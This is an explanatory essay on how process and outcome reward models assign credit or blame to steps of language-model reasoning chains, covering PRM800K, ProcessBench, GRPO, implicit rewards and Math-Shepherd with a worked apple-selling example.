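# Uniform, causal and weakest-link credit assignment for reasoning chains

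## What it means to credit or blame a step

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually work through a mathematical problem in writing before they give an answer. A program can quickly check the answer against the known solution, but checking the written steps takes a person who understands them. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps deserve credit or blame, given only whether the answer is right or wrong. Developers want to solve it so that they can find the errors in a model's reasoning and train models that make fewer of them. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where "right" and "wrong" have a fairly clear meaning.

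Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, described the problem of assigning credit in machines that learn from reward. The trainer of such a machine can detect success or failure without knowing how to solve the problem. But a complex strategy involves many decisions, and the single reward has to be divided among them. Minsky's remedy was to reward partial goals along the way. Language models make the division harder because one reward at the end has to cover so many tokens (words or pieces of words). *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for these models, cites an average of about 23,000 tokens for DeepSeek-R1 on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

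Even a much shorter problem shows the difficulty. A grocer has four crates of 15 apples. She throws out 12 bad apples and sells the rest in bags of 6 at $2 a bag. How much money does she take in?

| Step | Right chain | Faulty chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plan: count the apples, subtract the bad ones, bag the rest, multiply by the price | The same plan |
| 2 | 4 × 15 = 60 apples | 4 × 15 = 60 apples |
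| 3 | 60 − 12 = 48 apples | 60 − 12 = 42 apples |
| 4 | 48 ÷ 6 = 8 bags | 42 ÷ 6 = 7 bags |
| 5 | 8 × $2 = $16 | 7 × $2 = $14 |

Each column is a reasoning chain, the sequence of written steps a model takes from a question to a final answer. A prefix is the question plus the steps written so far. Each chain gets one final-answer label, which is "right" for $16 and "wrong" for $14. Credit is the share of that outcome that a rule assigns to one step, and blame is negative credit.

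Anyone who reads the faulty chain will blame step 3, but the label alone shows only that something in the five steps went wrong. Steps 4 and 5 are hard to judge even for a reader who sees the whole chain. Step 4 wrongly concludes that there are 7 bags, but 42 ÷ 6 is 7, and the step follows correctly from the one before it.

### Why step labels are scarce

A reward model scores another model's output. An outcome reward model gives the whole chain one score, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained both kinds at OpenAI. Their outcome model learned to predict, at every token, whether the chain's final answer was correct. Their process model learned to predict, after each step, whether that step was correct. They argue that the outcome model's task is harder because it must learn to locate errors from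 labels that don't show where they are. On hard problems, most chains contain an error, so labelling another chain wrong adds little information. Step labels show how many steps were correct before the mistake and where the mistake occurred.

Human labellers supplied the step labels for PRM800K, the dataset behind the process model, by checking each step of model-written solutions to competition problems. They produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, and about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained after filtering. To qualify, each labeller had to agree with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on a 30-question test, and they were given further test questions during the work. Labelling was expensive enough that Lightman and colleagues used their largest PRM in place of humans for their controlled comparisons. *MM-PRM* (2025), which covers mathematical problems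 that include images, likewise describes manual labelling as costly, slow and hard to scale, particularly where it requires expert knowledge.

The dataset also shows that the final answer is a poor guide to whether individual steps are correct. Only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K end correctly, but 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct. These figures are skewed because the researchers deliberately chose convincing wrong solutions and most of the labelling stopped at the first mistake. Still, a wrong chain can consist mostly of correct steps, and a method that learns from final answers must account for this.

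Such a method produces an outcome-supervised PRM, a process reward model that learns without human step labels, and it needs a rule for assigning credit or blame to steps based on the final answer. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three such rules in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*. Uniform attribution gives every step the same credit for the outcome. Causal attribution scores a step by the estimated chance that a model continuing the chain from that step will reach a correct final answer. Weakest-link attribution treats a chain as correct only if every step is correct, so it blames the faulty step.

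### Validity, effect and push

"Step 3 deserves the blame" can mean that the step is invalid, that it changed the outcome, or that training should make it less likely. All three are true of the same step in the faulty apple chain, so they are easy to confuse. In other chains, a step can easily fit only one or two of these descriptions.

A step's validity depends only on the step and what precedes it. Jia and colleagues call a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding context. A reader can judge the step 60 − 12 = 42 from the preceding text and some arithmetic, without seeing what the model wrote next.

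A step's effect depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the model writes 42 in step 3, then returns to the right number without comment in step 4, divides 48 by 6 and gets $16 as its answer. Step 3 is still invalid, but it did no harm. Or suppose the plan in step 1 is to fill the bags crate by crate. That plan is valid, but 15 apples fill two and a half bags, and a weak model may well make a mistake with the halves, so the plan lowers the chance of a right answer.

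Zhang defines the effect of a step as the expected reward with the step as written minus the expected reward with a reference step in its place, keeping the situation before the step and the procedure for continuing after it the same. The effect depends on the reference step and on the model that continues the chain, so writing 42 has no single effect. A strong model that rereads its own work may recover from it nearly every time, while a weak model may never recover.

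Push is how strongly training raises or lowers a step's probability or, when a reward model is being trained, the step's score. Neither a step's validity nor its effect determines its push. Step 5 of the faulty chain, 7 × $2 = $14, is correct, but a training method could push it down because it belongs to a failed attempt. A model gains nothing from unlearning that multiplication. Step 2 is valid in both chains, but pushing it up would barely help a model that already multiplies 4 by 15 correctly every time.

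The literature does not always separate these. *AutoPRM* (2024) adopts the notion of a "significant error" from Uesato and colleagues' 2022 comparison of outcome and process feedback. Such an error is a step where the reasoning is incorrect, or one after which the model cannot reach the right solution without revising the step. The first criterion concerns validity and the second concerns effect. The PRM800K instructions mix the two in a similar way. A step counted as neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and as positive if it also made progress towards the solution. Early in the project, the labellers saw how far validity and progress can diverge when some chains got stuck in endless neutral steps that were sensible but led nowhere. Zhang warns against combining predictive value, plausibility and causal contribution into one unspecified number called "credit", and the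 warning seems right. Two methods may disagree about a step because one is wrong, or only because they measure different things.

### How a formula distributes the signal

When only the whole chain has a label, a PRM's step scores must be combined into one chain score that can be compared with it. The formula that combines them is called the aggregation, and it determines how much training raises or lowers each step's score.

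Write s₁, …, s₅ for the scores of the five steps, S for the chain score that the aggregation makes of them, and L for the loss, the number that training tries to reduce and that grows as S departs from the label. By the chain rule of calculus,

∂L/∂sₜ = (dL/dS) × (∂S/∂sₜ).

The factor dL/dS depends on how far the chain score is from the label and is the same for every step in the chain. The gradients for different steps therefore differ only through ∂S/∂sₜ, the derivative of the aggregation with respect to that step's score. This means the aggregation formula also determines how credit is divided among the steps.

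Suppose a half-trained PRM gives the faulty apple chain the scores in the first row below, where 1 means "surely correct". The scores are invented, and the derivatives are calculated from them.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Chain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step score | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | |
| Derivative, mean | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Derivative, product | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
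| Derivative, minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

Because the answer was wrong, training lowers the chain score. If that score is the mean of the step scores, training pushes the harmless plan down exactly as hard as the false subtraction in step 3. If it is the product, training pushes step 3 down roughly three times as hard as any other step, because the derivative for one step is the product of all the other scores, which is largest for the step with the lowest score. If it is the minimum, training pushes down only step 3. Jia and colleagues score steps by their probability of error, so they take a maximum where others take a minimum, and they note that their formula also assigns all credit to a single item.

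The derivative depends on the PRM's current scores, which may be wrong. If the PRM had given its lowest score to step 5, the minimum would have put all the blame on step 5, whether or not the mistake was there.

The principle does not apply when every step has its own label, as in PRM800K. The loss then compares each score directly with its label, without aggregation, and any theory of credit is already in the labels. A formula also distributes no training signal when it is used only to rank finished chains. Lightman and colleagues used their PRM this way, to pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. With neutral steps counted as positive, the product of the step scores led to a right answer on 78.2% of the problems and the minimum on 77.6%, a difference of three problems, though the two formulas would have produced very different signals in training.

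### The first error, and how ProcessBench scores it

To test whether a PRM finds the wrong step, researchers must agree on which step is wrong, but it is unclear how to label steps 4 and 5 of the faulty chain, which come after the error in step 3. In the main phase of PRM800K, labellers stopped at the first bad step. *AutoPRM* marks every step after the first error as incorrect. Jia and colleagues label prefixes instead of steps, so every prefix from step 3 onwards counts as faulty because it contains the error. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) labels a step by whether it is valid given its prefix, which, taken literally, makes 42 ÷ 6 = 7 valid.

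These conventions differ only after step 3, so the usual target is the first error, the earliest step that is false or does not follow from what comes before it. This criterion is also practical because, as Lightman and colleagues point out, a person judging a solution without an easily checked answer has to look for its first mistake anyway. The drawback is that later mistakes go unrecorded. If the faulty chain had later used a wrong price of $3 a bag, only the error in step 3 would be recorded.

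The standard test of this ability is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which contains solutions to 3,400 problems from four collections: 400 from GSM8K, whose grade-school problems are much like the one about the apples, and 1,000 each from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, whose problems reach competition or Olympiad difficulty. Twelve open models from the Qwen and LLaMA families wrote the solutions. Some models break their text into many fragments and others into a few long paragraphs, so the researchers had another model redraw the step boundaries without changing the content.

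Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics then looked for the earliest error in each solution, using a reference solution. An error could be a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or a missing justification. Three annotators read each solution at first, and more were added, up to a total of five, until three agreed. About 30% of the solutions were discarded, mostly because too few annotators agreed. Even among the faulty Omni-MATH solutions that were kept, the first three annotators had all agreed on only 47.8%. Experts can therefore disagree about whether a step is valid on hard problems, and ProcessBench contains only the solutions on which enough of them agreed.

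Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers for ProcessBench. Among the solutions with right answers, annotators found flawed steps in 3.5% of those from GSM8K, 18.8% from MATH, 32.2% from OlympiadBench and 51.8% from Omni-MATH. ProcessBench therefore calls a chain correct only if the annotators found no error in it, even when the final answer is right. This is a problem for any method that learns from final answers, because on the hardest problems about half of the chains labeled "right" contain a mistake.

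ProcessBench measures two accuracies: a, the share of faulty chains in which a model identifies exactly the first wrong step, and b, the share of correct chains in which it flags nothing. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which stays low unless both are high. A model that never flags anything scores 0% on faulty chains and 100% on correct ones, so its F1 is 0.

Jia and colleagues trained one of their PRMs with MathShepherd, a method that labels steps by causal attribution. This PRM scored 42.5% on the faulty chains of GSM8K and 97.4% on the correct ones. The F1 is 2 × 42.5 × 97.4 / (42.5 + 97.4) = 59.2, compared with an ordinary average of about 70. The PRM wrongly flagged an error in about 5 of 193 correct solutions and failed to identify the first error in about 119 of 207 faulty ones. The F1 does not distinguish between kinds of failure. For example, a model that flags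 step 4 of the faulty apple chain, one step late, gets the same zero on that chain as a model that flags nothing.

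## Uniform attribution: every step shares the outcome

Uniform attribution gives every step equal credit or blame for the outcome, without trying to find the first error. If the chain score is the sum of the step scores, its derivative with respect to each step score is 1, so every step score gets the same gradient. Using the mean also gives equal gradients. Jia and colleagues object that the rule ignores which step is responsible for the outcome, and this is true within a single chain. The main argument for the rule is that developers train on many thousands of chains, so a step that appears mostly in wrong chains is penalized more than one that appears in right and wrong chains alike.

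### The same label at every token

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained two kinds of verifiers, which are models that estimate whether a solution is correct. One kind made a single prediction about the finished solution. The other made a prediction after every token, and all its predictions within a solution had the same target, a label for whether the final answer was correct.

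The two apple chains show why equal targets need not produce equal predictions. Suppose the training data contain one copy of each. Steps 1 and 2 are identical in both, so the same prefix is labelled "right" once and "wrong" once, and the prediction with the smallest error is 0.5. The chains first differ at step 3. The label is always "right" after 60 − 12 = 48 and always "wrong" after 60 − 12 = 42, so the best predictions are 1 and 0. In the faulty chain, the drop from 0.5 to 0 locates the error at step 3, although nobody labelled that step.

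Cobbe and colleagues describe their token-level verifier as a value function, which is a function that gives the expected reward from a certain point onwards. Predicting at every token was harder and noisier than predicting once for the whole solution, and training was slower at first, but the token-level verifier ended up ahead. It was still improving late in training, long after the solution-level verifier had shown signs of overfitting, that is, of fitting its training examples too closely to do well on new ones. Real solutions seldom share their exact wording, so a verifier has to generalise between prefixes that are only similar, and its estimates are much rougher than in the example with two chains.

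### One advantage for the whole answer

Reinforcement learning applies the same rule to the policy, the model that writes the chains. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the policy writes a group of answers to one question. Each answer i gets a reward rᵢ, here 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, give the advantage, the number by which training raises or lowers the probability of a step, as

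aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group).

Every token of answer i receives the same aᵢ.

Suppose the policy answers the apple question eight times and gets the correct answer, $16, twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each token of a right answer gets 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each token of a wrong answer gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If the faulty apple chain is among the six wrong answers, its plan and its correct multiplication 4 × 15 = 60 get −0.58, the same as its false subtraction. If all eight answers were wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the group would provide no signal, even if a reader could find the mistake in each one.

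The original GRPO loss also divides each answer's contribution by its length. Each token in a 400-token wrong answer therefore gets a quarter of the weight of a token in a 100-token wrong answer. DAPO, a variant that Yu and colleagues published in 2025, instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so that every token has the same weight. According to Sullivan and Koller, this version is now the standard GRPO loss in common training software.

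Equal advantages don't change all probabilities equally. A language model computes a raw score for each possible next token and turns these scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the raw score of the token the model wrote in proportion to the advantage times 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If the model writes 60 after "4 × 15 =" with probability 0.99, this product has a size of only about 0.58 × 0.01 ≈ 0.006. If it writes 42 after "60 − 12 =" with probability 0.3, the size is about 0.40. One failed chain therefore does little to lower the probability of a correct multiplication that the model already writes almost every time.

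### Implicit reward models

An implicit reward model scores a chain by comparing two language models, one in training and one fixed as a reference. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, define the score of a chain y as

r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to the chain, and β is a constant, set to 0.05 in their experiments. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so r(y) is a sum with one log-ratio for each token. Training raises r(y) for chains with right answers and lowers it for the others. Every term of the sum gets the same push, and no step needs a label.

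After training, a step's score is its own part of the sum. If the reference model gives the token 42 in step 3 a probability of 0.3 and the trained model gives it 0.1, that token contributes 0.05 × ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ −0.055. A token that both models give a probability of 0.99 contributes nothing. Steps can therefore have very different learned scores even though they all received the same training signal.

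Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total of these scores up to step t has a definite meaning. It equals

β log E[exp(r(y)/β)],

where E is the average over all the ways in which the reference model might complete the chain from that point. This quantity always lies between the ordinary mean of r(y) over the completions and its maximum. It approaches the maximum as β shrinks towards zero and the mean as β grows. On this basis they argue that anyone who trains an outcome reward model in this form gets a process reward model for free. The proof guarantees less than that may suggest, because r(y) is the score the model itself assigns and not the actual correctness of the answer. The equation holds for any two language models, even before training. It ensures that step scores are consistent with chain scores, but whether either is right about the mathematics depends on what the model learned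 from the labels.

The practical attraction of uniform attribution is that it takes less computation. Yuan and colleagues estimate that labelling steps by sampling completions from each one takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome reward model. They trained on 33,000 mathematical problems with eight solutions each, and further training on step labels obtained by sampling brought no improvement. However, they ranked finished chains by the lowest step score in each, although they had trained the model on the sum. Their results therefore reflect uniform attribution in training and something close to the weakest-link rule in ranking.

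Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, argue that summing the step scores leaves unclear how any particular step relates to the outcome, which makes the credit ambiguous and invites reward hacking, where the measured reward rises while the model gets no better at the task. In the apple chain, for example, adding 1 to the score of step 2 and subtracting 1 from the score of step 3 changes neither the chain score nor the loss, so training on that chain cannot distinguish the two sets of scores. In their tests on MATH500, the implicit model also guided a step-by-step search worse than every other reward model they compared, though they were promoting a rival method.

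### What averaging can recover

Other chains can resolve the ambiguity if they contain some of the same steps and end differently. The eight answers to the apple question all start with the same plan and the same multiplication. Five then write 42 and reach a wrong answer. Three write 48, but one of these goes wrong in the next step by dividing 48 by 6 and getting 9. The table adds up the advantages each written step receives.

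| Step as written | In right chains | In wrong chains | Total advantage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 × 15 = 60 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 − 12 = 48 | 2 | 1 | +2.89 | +0.96 |
| 60 − 12 = 42 | 0 | 5 | −2.89 | −0.58 |
| 48 ÷ 6 = 8 | 2 | 0 | +3.46 | +1.73 |
| 48 ÷ 6 = 9 | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 42 ÷ 6 = 7 | 0 | 5 | −2.89 | −0.58 |

The unfair blame on the plan and the multiplication cancels, because the total credit from the two right chains equals the total blame from the six wrong ones. The false subtraction gets strong blame, and the correct one gets credit. Uniform attribution produces this result without checking any individual step. But the correct division 42 ÷ 6 = 7 gets as much blame as the subtraction before it. It occurs only in chains that have already gone wrong, so no right chain can offset its blame, however many chains the policy samples.

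### The process reward model inside GRPO

Sullivan and Koller formalize this kind of count. They group the answers by the text they share from the beginning and call each shared stretch a step. Each step's reward is the average outcome of all the answers that contain it after the same prefix. In the example, the step 60 − 12 = 48 gets 2/3, since two of the three chains that contain it end with the right answer. Its advantage is (2/3 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +0.96, as in the table. Sullivan and Koller prove that training with these step rewards gives exactly the same loss as GRPO with one reward for each whole answer.

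Where several answers share a prefix, the model computes the same probability for the next shared token in each of them, so their contributions to the loss at that token differ only in the advantages aᵢ. The sum of these advantages equals the number of answers times their average, so replacing each answer's advantage with that average leaves the total unchanged. Because the advantage is a linear function of the reward, this average is also the advantage of the average reward.

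The theorem requires the loss to weight all tokens equally, as in DAPO. If each answer's contribution is divided by its length, answers that share a step but differ in length no longer count equally. The proof also assumes a single update for each batch of answers, since with more updates GRPO's limits on how far a probability may move take effect. The hidden step rewards matter only if answers share prefixes. To check this, Sullivan and Koller trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematical problems. With six answers to a question, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no overlap beyond what all six answers shared, and with 36 answers, none of 1,100 did. Two answers with the same few opening words are enough for a group to count, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Stronger evidence is that the share of text in overlapping stretches rose sharply as the model's accuracy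 levelled off.

The theorem weakens the objection that GRPO treats every step alike, but it doesn't show that GRPO finds errors. The average outcome after a shared prefix estimates the chance of success from that point, and a small group provides only a few samples for that estimate. Once an answer's wording differs from all the others, every remaining token gets that one answer's outcome. In long answers to hard problems, much of the reasoning may come after that point.

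Sullivan and Koller also found a flaw in the hidden rewards. In one of their examples, six answers have rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the best answer shares its opening with the two worst. Those three answers average 0.33, below the group's 0.42, so the opening gets an advantage of −0.22. The loss counts this negative advantage three times, once for each answer that contains the opening, and training therefore makes the start of the best answer less likely.

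Sullivan and Koller tested how much harm this can do in an artificial task where a small model chose left or right four times. One path earned the full reward of 1, paths that began the same way earned a negative reward, and all others earned 0.7. When the paths shared one move and the negative reward was −1, models trained with GRPO produced the best path early in training but never in the last 50 steps. Their remedy, λ-GRPO, divides each token's loss by the number of answers that share the step, so that a step counts once however often it occurs. With this change, the models chose the best path about 75% of the time. The task was designed to trigger the flaw, so these results are little guide to how often it matters in ordinary training.

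### When final answers are statistically enough

The averaging argument raises the question of how many chains it takes. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, give a mathematical answer for data that an existing policy has already produced. Each chain comes with only its total reward, which they take to be a sum of unknown step rewards. They choose the reward function whose step rewards, added up along each chain, come closest to the observed totals. Then they fill in the missing step rewards and hand the data to any algorithm that expects them. When they use the fitted rewards to estimate how well a new policy will do, the error is with high probability at most a constant times

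H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / N).

Here H is the number of steps, N the number of chains, |R| the number of candidate reward functions and δ the permitted chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some situation and how often the old policy did.

Learning from totals is therefore "no more statistically difficult" than learning from step rewards, but only up to powers of H. To keep this bound on the error the same, N still has to grow with the cube of H, so doubling the length of the chains requires eight times as many chains. The theorem rules out exponential growth, which had seemed likely. Suppose there are 20 choices between two actions, the old policy chose at random each time, and the new policy always chooses the first action. The ratio is 2 at each choice, but 2²⁰, or about a million, for the whole sequence.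 Earlier analyses depended on the ratio for the whole sequence.

The proof must handle the same ambiguity that affects implicit reward models, where an error in one step's score cancels an error in another's. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie use the fact that different chains can pass through the same situation. If the fitted rewards were too high on some routes to that situation and too low on others, no single correction afterwards could make all the totals correct. The errors before and after each frequently visited situation must therefore be nearly constant across routes, which keeps the errors along a whole chain small.

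This condition is hard to meet for language models. When each token is an action, the situation is the entire text so far, so two chains with different wording never arrive at the same one. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie note, in discussing a related training method, that coverage of situations then amounts to coverage of whole chains, so the saving disappears. A reader would say that two apple chains that reach 48 in different words are in the same position, but the theorem can treat them that way only if someone defines the situation as "48 good apples, bags of 6, $2 a bag".

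The theorem is also about finding a good policy, not finding errors. A final-answer label fits the theorem's assumptions if the last step gets the whole reward and every earlier step gets zero. Those step rewards rank policies correctly but don't show where a chain went wrong.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to a policy that collects new data as it learns. Learning from outcomes is again almost as efficient as learning from step rewards if coverage is good. But some problems that a learner can solve in a moderate number of attempts with step rewards take exponentially more attempts with only the outcome. The equivalence therefore depends on good coverage, which ordinary token-level text generation lacks.

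### Where uniform attribution goes wrong

Correct steps before an error get unfair blame whenever too few correct chains contain them. The valid but awkward plan to fill the bags crate by crate would appear mainly in a weak model's wrong chains, so averaging over more chains would not remove the blame. The average would fairly estimate the plan's effect but wrongly mark the plan as invalid. Jia and colleagues similarly argue that spreading credit more evenly over a chain increases the risk that a reward model learns to flag correct prefixes of wrong chains. In their experiments, more even weighting did worse on the easy problems of GSM8K but better on Olympiad problems.

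Faulty steps get credit when the chain reaches the right answer by luck. Suppose one of the two correct chains in the group of eight had included the false step 60 − 12 = 42 but then used 48 anyway. That step would have received an advantage of +1.73. Averaged over this chain and the five wrong chains with the same error, the step's advantage would rise from −0.58 to −0.19, so a single lucky recovery would remove two thirds of the blame. This would happen often on the hardest problems in ProcessBench, where about half the right answers rest on flawed reasoning.

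Lightman and colleagues call such false positives the main weakness of final-answer checking, and one of their experiments separates this weakness from the lack of step labels. They trained one reward model on final-answer checks, another on whole-solution labels from their largest PRM, and a third on step labels from the same PRM. Whole-solution labels worked noticeably better than final-answer checks, and step labels worked better than both at every amount of data. Cleaner outcome labels therefore closed only part of the gap between final-answer checks and step labels.

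Uniform attribution makes it harder to identify bad steps in longer chains. In an answer of 23,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1's average on AIME problems, a false statement of 20 tokens makes up less than 0.1% of the text and gets the same small share of the blame. Averaging has to separate the statement's effect from the noise of the rest of the chain. With a success rate of 25%, a step that lowers the chance of success by 25 percentage points stands out after a few appearances. If a step lowers it by only one point, its expected advantage is −0.01/0.433 ≈ −0.023, while advantages have a standard deviation of 1. It takes about 1,900 independent appearances before the random error of the average is as small as the effect. Long chains tend to contain many such steps, and their exact wording hardly ever recurs.

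*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) treats learning from outcomes as a search for the wrong step among n hidden locations. It concludes that learning from outcomes takes more examples than learning from step labels, by a factor that grows as n/ln n. This expression is about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100, but it gives only the rate of growth, and the actual factors also depend on unspecified constants. The paper does report a measured ratio of 6.7 for chains of 20 steps. Its result is compatible with the theorem of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, which allows any difference that grows no faster than a power of the length.

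## Causal attribution by re-running the chain from each step

Under GRPO, the credit for a chain's opening steps, or prefix, depends on the outcomes of the few answers that happen to share it. In causal attribution, researchers generate such answers deliberately by cutting a chain off after each step and having a model finish it several times from there. They then check the final answers. Each completion is a rollout, and the model that writes it is the completer. A prefix's rollout success rate is the share of its rollouts that end in the right answer.

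### Success rates and the changes between them

Three quantities are called "causal": the success rate of a prefix, the change one step makes to that rate, and the effect of replacing one step with another. Suppose a completer answers the apple question correctly in 70% of its attempts. The table gives invented values for the completer's success rate after each step of the faulty chain.

| Prefix ends with | Success rate | Change made by the step |
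|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.70 | |
| Step 1, the plan | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| Step 2, 4 × 15 = 60 | 0.80 | +0.05 |
| Step 3, 60 − 12 = 42 | 0.10 | −0.70 |
| Step 4, 42 ÷ 6 = 7 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Step 5, 7 × $2 = $14 | 0 | −0.05 |

The changes add up to −0.70, which is the last rate minus the first, because every intermediate rate is added once and subtracted once. The last rate is always 1 or 0, since the answer is already written by then. Every right chain for this question therefore has a total credit of +0.30, and every wrong chain has a total of −0.70. The small gains of steps 1 and 2 offset the small losses of steps 4 and 5, so step 3 accounts for the whole net loss.

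Step 5 looks worst by success rate alone, although its calculation, 7 × $2 = $14, is correct. Changes in the rate point to step 3 instead, but they don't measure validity either. If the completer wrote 4 × 15 = 60 every time, that step would leave the rate unchanged and earn no credit, despite being correct.

The change in success rate at a step compares that step with the average of what the completer would have written in its place. Suppose that after step 2 the completer writes 48 in 80% of its attempts and then succeeds 97.5% of the time, and otherwise writes 42 and succeeds 10% of the time. The average success rate is 0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.80, as in the table. Writing 42 lowers this rate by 0.70, while replacing 42 with 48 would raise the rate by 0.875. In Zhang's terms, these are different quantities because the two comparisons use different reference steps. Most rollout methods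 only estimate the success rate.

### How Math-Shepherd labels steps

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". They trained two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on GSM8K and MATH and sampled 15 solutions per problem from each. Removing duplicates left about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. They used another model, LLemma-7B, as the completer, which continued each solution eight times from every step.

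If m of the N rollouts from a prefix reach the right answer, the last step of that prefix can get either of two labels:

soft label = m/N

hard label = 1 if m ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose step 3 wrongly computes 60 − 12 = 42, and only one of eight rollouts from that step corrects the value to 48 and reaches the right answer, $16. Step 3 then gets a soft label of 0.125, the fraction of rollouts that succeed, and a hard label of 1, because at least one succeeds. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) still starts from these two estimates.

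The PRM learns to predict the labels with a cross-entropy loss, which is smallest on average when the prediction equals the average label. With soft labels, the ideal prediction is the success rate p. With hard labels, it is the chance that at least one rollout succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)^N. With eight rollouts, that chance is 0.57 for the prefix that ends in 42, where p is 0.10, so a PRM that had learned its hard labels perfectly would rate the false subtraction as more likely right than wrong.

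Wang and colleagues trained on hard labels for convenience, because using one token for "has potential" and another for "no potential" let them train the PRM as an ordinary language model. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, also defend hard labels on principle. They hold that in logical reasoning a prefix should count as correct if any rollout from it succeeds. If models never repaired a mistake or reached a right answer by luck, one success would prove that the prefix was sound. Failures would prove much less, since a completer can fail from a good prefix. On that assumption, more rollouts could only improve the labels.

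Wang and colleagues checked this against 160 steps from GSM8K that they had labelled by hand. With LLaMA2-70B as the completer and four rollouts per step, 86% of the hard labels were correct. Two older methods, which compare steps with those of reference solutions, reached at most about 76%. The small sample gives a margin of error of about five percentage points, and GSM8K problems are easy. The accuracy of the hard labels also fell with more than four rollouts, which is more troubling for the argument of principle. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to false positives, wrong steps labelled "correct".

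### More rollouts, different mistakes

The fall occurs because the rule "correct if any rollout succeeds" can mislabel both wrong and correct prefixes. If the completer repairs a wrong prefix 5% of the time, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66, so the rule labels the prefix correct with probability 0.34. If the completer reaches the right answer from a correct but difficult prefix 10% of the time, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, so the rule labels the prefix wrong with that probability.

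| Rollouts | Wrong prefix (5% success) passes as correct | Correct prefix (10% success) fails as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 66% |
| 8 | 34% | 43% |
| 16 | 56% | 19% |
| 64 | 96% | 0.1% |

Extra rollouts make it less likely that a difficult correct prefix is marked wrong, but more likely that a wrong prefix is marked correct. No number of rollouts makes both mistakes rare, and the best number depends on which kind of prefix is more common in the data. There are few difficult correct prefixes when the problems are easy and the completer is strong, which fits the early peak that Wang and colleagues saw on GSM8K.

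On the faulty apple chain, this rule blames the wrong step more often with more rollouts. With eight rollouts, the first step with no success is step 3 (the false subtraction) in 43% of cases, step 4 in 38% and step 5 (a correct multiplication) in 19%. With 64 rollouts, it is step 5 in 96% of cases, because some rollout nearly always recovers from the earlier steps.

Soft labels don't have this defect. Extra rollouts bring them closer to the true success rate, and Wang and colleagues found that they kept approaching the human labels as N grew. With only eight rollouts, however, they are coarse. The drop of 0.70 at step 3 is about four times its standard error, so it would be easy to detect. The gain of 0.05 at step 2 would be indistinguishable from noise, and making it twice its standard error would take about 560 rollouts from each prefix.

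The evidence is mixed on whether soft or hard labels train a better PRM. Wang and colleagues saw no substantial difference. Luo and colleagues found that a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, against 63.3% with hard labels. Their test set was small, and they don't explain how its steps were labeled. If the labels came from rollouts too, the test would measure agreement with the completer rather than mathematical correctness.

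### OmegaPRM: searching for the first error

Running rollouts from every step takes a lot of compute. At eight rollouts per step, a ten-step solution needs 80. Luo and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoid most of this computation with OmegaPRM, a method that searches only for the first error.

The method runs a binary search on a chain with a wrong answer, starting with eight rollouts sampled from the middle. If any rollout succeeds, the method treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. If all fail, it searches the first half. It then repeats the test from the middle of that half. A chain of 16 pieces takes four tests, or 32 rollouts, instead of the 128 needed to test every piece. Luo and colleagues cut solutions into pieces by length rather than at line breaks, so a piece may not be a complete thought.

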